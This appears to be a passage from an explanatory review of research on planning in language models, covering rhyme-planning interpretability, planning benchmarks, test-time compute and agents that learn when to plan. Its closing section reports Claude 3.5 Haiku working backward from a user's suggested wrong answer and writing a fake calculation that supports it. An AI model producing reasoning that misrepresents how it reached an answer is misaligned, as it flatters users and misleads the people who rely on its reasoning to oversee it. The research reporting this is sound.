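Nainani and colleagues also gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot poem. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met their criteria for planning. The model produced "habit" only at the last word, when features for the sounds in "grab it" combined with features for compulsion. The researchers concluded that the model had improvised and that planning is not universal in language models.

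Maar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations on lines ending in one rhyme and on lines ending in another. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. For example, Gemma-2-9B originally followed a first line ending in "wing" with one about soaring "where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote about soaring "bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models used the new rhyme after the change about as often as they had used the original rhyme without it.

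To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second line of each poem the models had written and removed its last word. A model then had to complete a fragment such as "And stood for years, enduring every" without seeing the first line or being told that the fragment came from a poem. All 23 models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. In lines where the researchers had changed the rhyme, the models supplied the new one about as often. The rhyme had therefore influenced the words written before it.

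Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in Qwen-3, although Maar and colleagues' study also included Qwen-3 models. They changed the rhyme, which succeeded about 40% of the time for exact rhymes in the larger models, and then removed the line's last word. With the change still in place, the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme from the altered line than from the original one.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line favours its rhyme more than chance would. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the line helps a model that is already aiming for that rhyme, which leaves the line less room to make a difference. Both studies found that, in the models they examined closely, the rhyme has most of its influence near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen describe models that write most of the second line with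 little planning and then look back for the rhyme. Their larger models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but rarely a whole line.

Nainani and colleagues' test is stricter in another way. The model must have a feature for a particular word, and suppressing that feature must change the next token and at least one later token before the planned word. A model that prepares for any word ending in "-ight" can pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail this one.

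### Information that is present and information that is used

Ma and Rui found another reason for the disagreement. They tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights, by training probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each token was.

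They then tested whether the models used this information. In one example, the first line ended in "fright", and they replaced some of the model's activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the model was using the rhyme carried by these activations, the second line would now rhyme with "fear". In one case it did, ending "hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

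| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information stored at the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the first line's last word, and from about layer 30 it depended on the line break. Five attention heads moved most of the information there. Replacing only what these heads carried changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. The other models also stored rhyme information at the line break but took the rhyme from the first line's last word.

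This weakens some of the earlier evidence. Replacing every activation on the word "fright" with those for "fear" is much like changing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will then rhyme with "fear", including one that uses the first line only when it reaches the end of the second. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by intervening at the first line's last word, but the same intervention at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Their test with the first line removed is better evidence of planning, because it shows that the words before the rhyme had changed.

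Size doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui don't know which feature of Gemma's design or training is responsible. They used only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate for individual pairs in the best layer ranged from 40% to 90%. They also note that activations inserted at the line break may affect the rhyme even if the model uses that position less when it runs normally.

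### Why a model might learn so little planning

Hanna and Ameisen think backward planning takes a lot of training to learn, because each case needs its own method. The Qwen models chose articles and rhymes through different circuits. Maar and colleagues likewise found that rhyming and question answering depended on different attention heads. These findings fit a collection of specific procedures better than Wentworth's general-purpose search.

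The usual training method may also do little to encourage planning. In the first stage of training, a model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct token, whatever it predicted. Suppose it fails to anticipate the word "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an". The text supplies "an", and the model can then predict "accountant" easily. The mistake slightly increases the loss on one token, and the model never has to recover from it.

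In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own tokens, so a poor choice can spoil the rest of the answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan. Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. The earlier version already planned in some coding tasks, though less successfully than the tuned version, and was just as reliable in cases where it improvised. Instruction tuning seems to have improved the model's existing ability to plan.

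### How far ahead a model prepares

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how far ahead small transformers prepare. They trained the networks on artificial tasks, compressed the activations into a limited set of codes, and calculated the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and those for each later token. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if the two are unrelated.

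The mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens when the task was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar, but it stayed high for later steps when the task was to find a path through a graph. On short paths, with two points to find between the start and the goal, the prompt's activations held more information about the second point than the first, as one would expect if the network partly worked backward from the goal. The same network design can therefore prepare further ahead when the task requires it.

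Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for planning of whole paragraphs. They took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break and inserted them into a copy of the model that had an empty prompt. They then compared the paragraph the copy wrote with the one the original model wrote. The copy scored 0.43 for similarity, compared with 0.20 for unrelated text and 0.82 for a second attempt with the full text. Translating the activations directly into text scored 0.55, and showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50.

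The activations at the break therefore held about as much information as five tokens of the text to come. They usually indicated the subject but few details. At the start of a whole document, the researchers could recover the general subject about half the time, but much less of the detail.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when this information appears, using Gemma-2-9B. The prompt asked for a paragraph on one topic and then a paragraph on another, so both topics were available from the beginning. Text generated from the model's activations just before the break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the second paragraph, but this rose to 0.48 at the break. The model seems not to have used the second topic until then, which was possible because the prompt was still available.

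Pochinkov and colleagues count information about later text as a plan if they can decode it. Hanna and Ameisen object that this standard is too weak. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the model doesn't need a plan to continue the series. Inserting activations into a copy of the model without the original prompt is a somewhat stronger test. It shows that the model can use them, but not that it relied on them when it had the whole prompt.

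### A workspace for deliberate processing

Psychologists who distinguish deliberate from automatic thinking often define deliberate thinking by its use of working memory. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction within language models. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that a small part of the brain's activity is available for reasoning and speech while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person planning where to go shopping while their brain controls their posture without their noticing.

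*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (MindBlog, 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how each activation affects a model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers who built the tool call this set of representations the J-space, and report that it has all five properties they expect of a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache describe the J-space as lying in a band of intermediate layers (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Their commentary isn't fully independent, because they exchanged questions with one of the researchers while the study was still changing.

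If these results hold up, a model could hold a goal or an intermediate result in its J-space and use it flexibly without writing anything, so deliberate processing could happen within the forward pass as well as in written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues had found a simple example of an intermediate result in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

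A workspace doesn't make the chain of steps any longer, though. If it occupies only some of the layers, deliberate processing in one pass has fewer steps available than the network as a whole. Holding something in a workspace also isn't planning, just as using working memory isn't. Because the lens finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, it might miss a plan in another form, such as the paths that DRC represents across its board.

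### Committing to a word and comparing plans

A model that chooses "rabbit" before it writes the line has a goal, but it may not have compared "rabbit" with other words. A person might think of "rabbit" and "habit", imagine a line for each and keep the better one.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, and it used "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". But the experiments didn't show that it had drafted a line for each word or estimated which line would be better. It may simply have used the word with the stronger feature, as DRC chooses the stronger path. However, nobody has found a process that drafts lines of verse the way DRC extends its paths.

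Ustaomeroglu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a network represents several plans. Each of their graphs had two correct paths to the goal and one wrong path, a decoy that shared no points with either. When the network gave one correct path, they checked whether its activations before the answer also held information about the other. On short paths, with ordinary training, the activations had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths the ratio was 1.45, and the network found a correct path 60% of the time, compared with 92% on short ones.

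Training the network to predict several tokens at once raised its accuracy on long paths to 85% and the ratio to 1.82. On short paths, the same training slightly lowered both. In these experiments, the networks that solved a task more reliably also kept more information about the path they didn't use.

These networks had evidently computed something about more than one route before they answered. They may have done this as Saparov and colleagues' transformers do, by marking every point that can reach the goal, which would cover both correct paths without representing either as a separate plan. Both paths were the same length, so neither was a better answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues didn't alter the activations to test whether the information about the unused path affected the answer.

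## Planning in written reasoning, and when it is worth the cost

A language model that can't compare several courses of action within a single forward pass may still be able to compare them in its written reasoning.

### More steps in sequence

If a model with 80 layers writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, it can take up to 80,000 sequential steps of computation instead of about 80, because each token goes back into the first layer on the next pass. Each token carries only a few bits, so the model has to put intermediate results into words. Once it has written "the ring road takes 17 minutes", it doesn't need to add up that route again.

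William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, also showed that it can solve every problem in P if the number of steps it writes can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. One such problem is finding the best policy for a fully listed Markov decision process, which is probably too hard for a single pass. But the general planning problem that Bylander studied is PSPACE-complete, so if P and PSPACE differ, no model can solve every case of it, even with that many written steps.

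### How models learned to check and backtrack

The first models to reason in writing did so because people asked them to or showed them worked examples. Worked examples seldom include mistakes, so they teach little about recovering from them. Training with reinforcement learning teaches this better. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model trained this way, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a detailed account of a similar method in January 2025.

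The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Nobody marks the individual steps. Suppose attempts in which the model checks its work succeed 60% of the time, and other attempts succeed 40% of the time. Because attempts with checking succeed more often, training will make the model check more. Abandoning a dead end or trying a second method can become more common in the same way.

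DeepSeek used this method on a model called R1-Zero without first showing it examples of such reasoning. During training, the model wrote longer and longer texts and began to recheck its earlier steps. Its score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Because the reward depended mainly on the final answer, training did little to keep the reasoning short, and a developer who wants shorter reasoning has to penalize length.

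### Which parts of the text are planning

Suppose a model is choosing a route for a delivery van and writes: "The bridge route takes 12 minutes, but the bridge is closed. The ring road takes 9 minutes to the roundabout and 8 more to the address, so 17. The station road takes 6 and then 10, so 16. Take the station road." This is planning, because the model proposes three routes, predicts the result of each and picks the quickest one that works. Adding 9 and 8 is part of the planning but wouldn't be planning on its own. If the model had written "the address is to the north and the ring road goes north, so take the ring road", it would have been applying a heuristic, even though it wrote out its reasoning.

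Real reasoning can be harder to classify. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, give a summary of how Google's Gemini 3 Pro reasoned about a problem in Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks. There were 50 blocks, and the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. The model worked up both stacks and found seven blocks on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. It then listed the moves that would put those ten blocks on the table, followed by the move that would put block 3 on block 16.

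The summary doesn't compare different plans, and the problem doesn't require it. Moving each of the ten covering blocks to the table takes two actions, and the final placement takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 actions. Moving the covering blocks to the table and then making the final placement gives the shortest plan for every problem of this type. The model predicted the results of its actions, but it could have chosen them by following this rule.

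The amount of text Gemini wrote supports the same conclusion. When it succeeded, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step of the shortest plan, or about 1,000 tokens for 22 steps and 4,700 for 100. If it had written out every possible sequence of moves, the text would have grown exponentially with the length of the plan. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model carries out a procedure step by step and uses the text as working memory, though they can't rule out that it repeats a familiar pattern.

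### Success on planning problems

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems, but almost none when the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words, which suggested that it depended on familiar wording. A year later, an early version of o1 solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the reworded ones.

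*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared later models with classical planners, which are search programs for problems like those in STRIPS. The researchers created 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and truck delivery. Some of the larger tasks had known solutions of more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt at each task, and a program checked its plan. In the updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, GPT-5 solved 205 and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none.

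The models did worse when the researchers disguised the names, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was still competitive with the best planners. Part of its success therefore depends on the names' meanings, which a classical planner doesn't use. Corrêa and colleagues compared the number of tasks solved, not the computation used, so their results don't show that a language model plans efficiently.

GPT-5 also loses much less accuracy than older models as plans get longer. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-4o was correct on 36% of tasks that needed up to five steps and 4% of those that needed more than twenty. GPT-5 was correct on 78% of the shorter tasks and 75% of the longer ones. If most of GPT-5's failures came from small, independent errors at each step, its success rate should have fallen much further.

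Other tests show much lower success rates. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), four models prompted in six ways solved an average of only 30% of solvable Blocksworld tasks, although the best combination of model and prompt solved 62.5%. With these prompts, the models never identified an unsolvable task as unsolvable.

### Plans that work but waste moves

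A model can solve a problem without finding a good plan. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) gave seven models four-by-four sliding puzzles, some with cells the tiles couldn't enter. The models had to give the whole list of moves at once, without tools or feedback. The shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each model attempted 320 puzzles three times.

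| Model | Attempts that solved the puzzle | Attempts with a shortest solution | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

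The two weakest models wasted fewer moves than Sonnet and Sol, partly because the puzzles they solved tended to be shorter. The three strongest models wasted more on longer puzzles. On separate puzzles that needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra still solved every one but used about 71 extra moves on average.

These puzzles were also easier than most puzzles with solutions this long, because Cheng and Ling chose ones with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. People often solve sliding puzzles with a fixed routine, filling one row after another. This always works but takes more moves than necessary, and a model that did the same would produce similar results. Cheng and Ling don't show whether the models followed such a routine, and they don't report how many tokens the models used or whether the models reasoned in hidden text before answering.

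Gemini's results in Blocksworld show a similar gap. Bohnet and colleagues emphasise that Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners struggled or failed beyond about 25. But Gemini solved about 58% of the problems in that set, and only 21% with a shortest plan. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each stack, so that clearing one could interfere with the other, it still solved about 58%, but only 10% with a shortest plan. Its working plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The comparison with classical planners also favours a solver that exploits the special structure of these problems, since a short program using the clearing rule could solve all the simpler ones almost immediately.

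### What longer reasoning improves

A model can use extra computation at run time to write a longer text or make several separate attempts. In best-of-N, it makes N attempts and a scoring rule picks one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee et al., 2024) found that the best way to use the extra computation depended on how hard the problem was. Adapting the method to each problem was more than four times as efficient as best-of-N. On problems a small model could already solve some of the time, extra computation at run time let it outperform a model 14 times as large when both used the same total computation.

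In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared several methods for scaling test-time compute on eight open models, generating over 30 billion tokens. No method was always best, but the best result from any method improved as the compute budget grew.

Longer reasoning may help with some parts of planning more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions asked whether an action was possible or what it would change. Others asked whether a situation could ever be reached, or which landmarks a problem had. Landmarks are facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan. If a river separates a van from its destination, crossing the river is a landmark.

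The answers fitted a statistical model in which success requires two separate abilities, and the chance of success is the product of the chances for each. An AI model with a 90% chance on the first and 30% on the second succeeds 27% of the time. Raising the first to 99% increases this only to about 30%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to check actions and track their effects, but hardly changed the ability to deal with landmarks and reachability. The researchers also gave models files for recording unexplored states, visited states and dead ends. Eight models could use the files properly, but seven of them were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning.

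Landmarks and reachability matter because a planner can use them to decide which subgoals to aim for and which branches to ignore. If these results also hold for larger models, which the study didn't test, longer written reasoning will let a model check more steps but won't help it much in deciding where to search.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models did worse as they reasoned longer. In one, the prompt mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many there were, but also included up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or other calculations. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. The reasoning often reached the correct answer, then returned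 to the irrelevant details and ended with a wrong one.

When questions included five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. This result is harder to interpret because Gema and colleagues ranked five answers to the same question by length. A model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the error could have caused the length. R1's accuracy didn't fall this way when they asked it for particular amounts of reasoning. Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning in both kinds of test, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning itself did harm. They also found that models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests.

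The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested models on operating a computer and found that those that spent a larger share of their tokens on reasoning tended to succeed less often. That share was 8.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ran out of steps in 89% of rounds, often after repeating itself. But these models differ in many ways, so the correlation doesn't show that less reasoning would have helped Gemini. Unproductive reasoning can still be expensive. Each task Gemini solved cost $39.54, about 55 times the $0.72 per solved task for GPT-5.6 Luna.

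### Settings for how much to think

Developers let users adjust how much a model reasons. Among the 2025 models that Gema and colleagues describe, OpenAI's reasoning models had low, medium and high levels but no way to turn reasoning off, while users of Claude could turn it off or set a maximum number of tokens. Reasoning tended to be longer with a higher budget, but the relationship was loose. Similar settings are still in use. *CLASHarness*, for example, calculated its costs with every model at high effort.

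A user can use the value of computation to estimate whether a higher setting is worthwhile. If it raises the success rate from 60% to 80% and costs 10 cents more per problem, each additional success costs 50 cents. That is cheap for finding a fault in a program but expensive for choosing a restaurant. Using one setting for every problem wastes computation on the easy ones and may provide too little for the hard ones, so it would be better if the system could decide how much to use for each problem.

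### Agents that learn when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained agents to decide when to plan in five simulated tasks, including a small version of Sokoban, a maze and controlling a robot arm. At each decision, an agent could either take the action suggested by a learned rule or carry out a short, medium or long plan computed by an A* planner. Each action took one unit of time, and planning took half a unit for each step of the plan. Making and carrying out a ten-step plan therefore took 15 units, so following the rule was better if it reached the same place in fewer than 15 steps.

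The rule, which consisted of four neural networks, had learned only half of the tasks. The agent received a measure of how uncertain the networks' combined output was. Disagreement between the networks suggests that the situation is unlike those in training. The agent also received its distance from the goal and a short history of its recent choices. It could calculate all of this without planning, which avoids the regress of having to plan whether to plan.

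The agents that learned when to plan finished faster than any agent with a fixed strategy in all five tasks. In the box-pushing task, the learning agent averaged 24.3 units, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy (always making medium plans) and 133 for always following the rule. It used long plans for 56% of its decisions and the rule for the rest. In the task with a key and a locked door, its lead over the best fixed strategy was small (25.1 compared with 27.2), probably because medium-length plans happened to suit the stages of the task.

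When planning took longer, the agents planned less often but kept about the same mix of short and long plans. They also planned less when their actions sometimes had random results, because a long plan is more likely to go wrong before it ends. The agents had a perfect model of a world that didn't change while they planned, so the experiment leaves out the errors that can make real plans unreliable.

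*Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) studied when an agent should stop searching. The agent had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination of nine items without exceeding a weight limit. Before adding each item, it could explore its choices in a search tree, losing a small amount of reward for each search step. Earlier versions searched for a fixed number of steps, but this agent could stop at any time.

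In the basic task, with a penalty of 0.002 per step, the agent scored 0.933 and averaged three search steps per choice. The best version with a fixed search used nine steps and scored 0.900. The agent also learned to search at different times in different tasks. With a smaller penalty in the basic task, it did not search before choosing the first item and searched more before later ones. When finding the best combination earned a large bonus, it often searched for the maximum of 20 steps before choosing the first item, since one early mistake could rule out the bonus.

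Learning when to stop didn't always work. In a version with a smaller bonus and a penalty of 0.008, the agent searched too little and scored 1.21, compared with 1.60 for the best fixed search. Wang tested only small knapsack problems, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on larger ones.

### Turning reasoning back into quick answers

In their last experiment, Labiosa and Hanna trained the agent's quick rule on the planner's actions while the agent was still learning when to plan. The agent planned mainly where the rule was uncertain, so its planning produced training examples where the rule most needed them. As the rule improved, the agent planned less, and in all three tasks it eventually stopped planning. It could probably stop because it kept meeting the same limited set of tasks. If it kept meeting new situations, it would have a reason to continue planning.

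Developers of language models have a similar incentive. If written reasoning costs one cent per question, answering a million questions a day costs $10,000 a day. A developer can record the answers a model reaches after long reasoning and train a model to give them immediately, which is called distillation. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search in this way. Distillation should work when a quick rule gives nearly the same answers, as it often does for familiar problems. But a model can't learn to skip the written reasoning when the answer depends on more sequential steps than a single pass allows.

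A language model can also turn its reasoning into a program. In *GenePlan* (2026), a model writes a planner for one type of problem, and that planner then solves each new problem in an average of 0.49 seconds without running the model again. For at least one type, however, the planner solved no problems, while a classical planner given 30 minutes per problem solved most of them.

### Text and the computation behind it

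After distillation, a model could still write out a plan even if it no longer needed the text to choose its answer. More generally, written reasoning may not record the computation that determined the answer. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by five and confirmed the answer of 4. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the right answer is 3. The researchers traced the model's activations and found that it had worked backward from the suggested 4 to get 0.8.

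The model had the answer first, then wrote text that looked like the calculation leading to it. Such a model could likewise choose a route by habit and then write a comparison that favours it. This was one example from an older model, so it doesn't show how often written reasoning is misleading. Readers also often don't see all the reasoning a model produces. Google's public interface for Gemini, for instance, gives only a summary.
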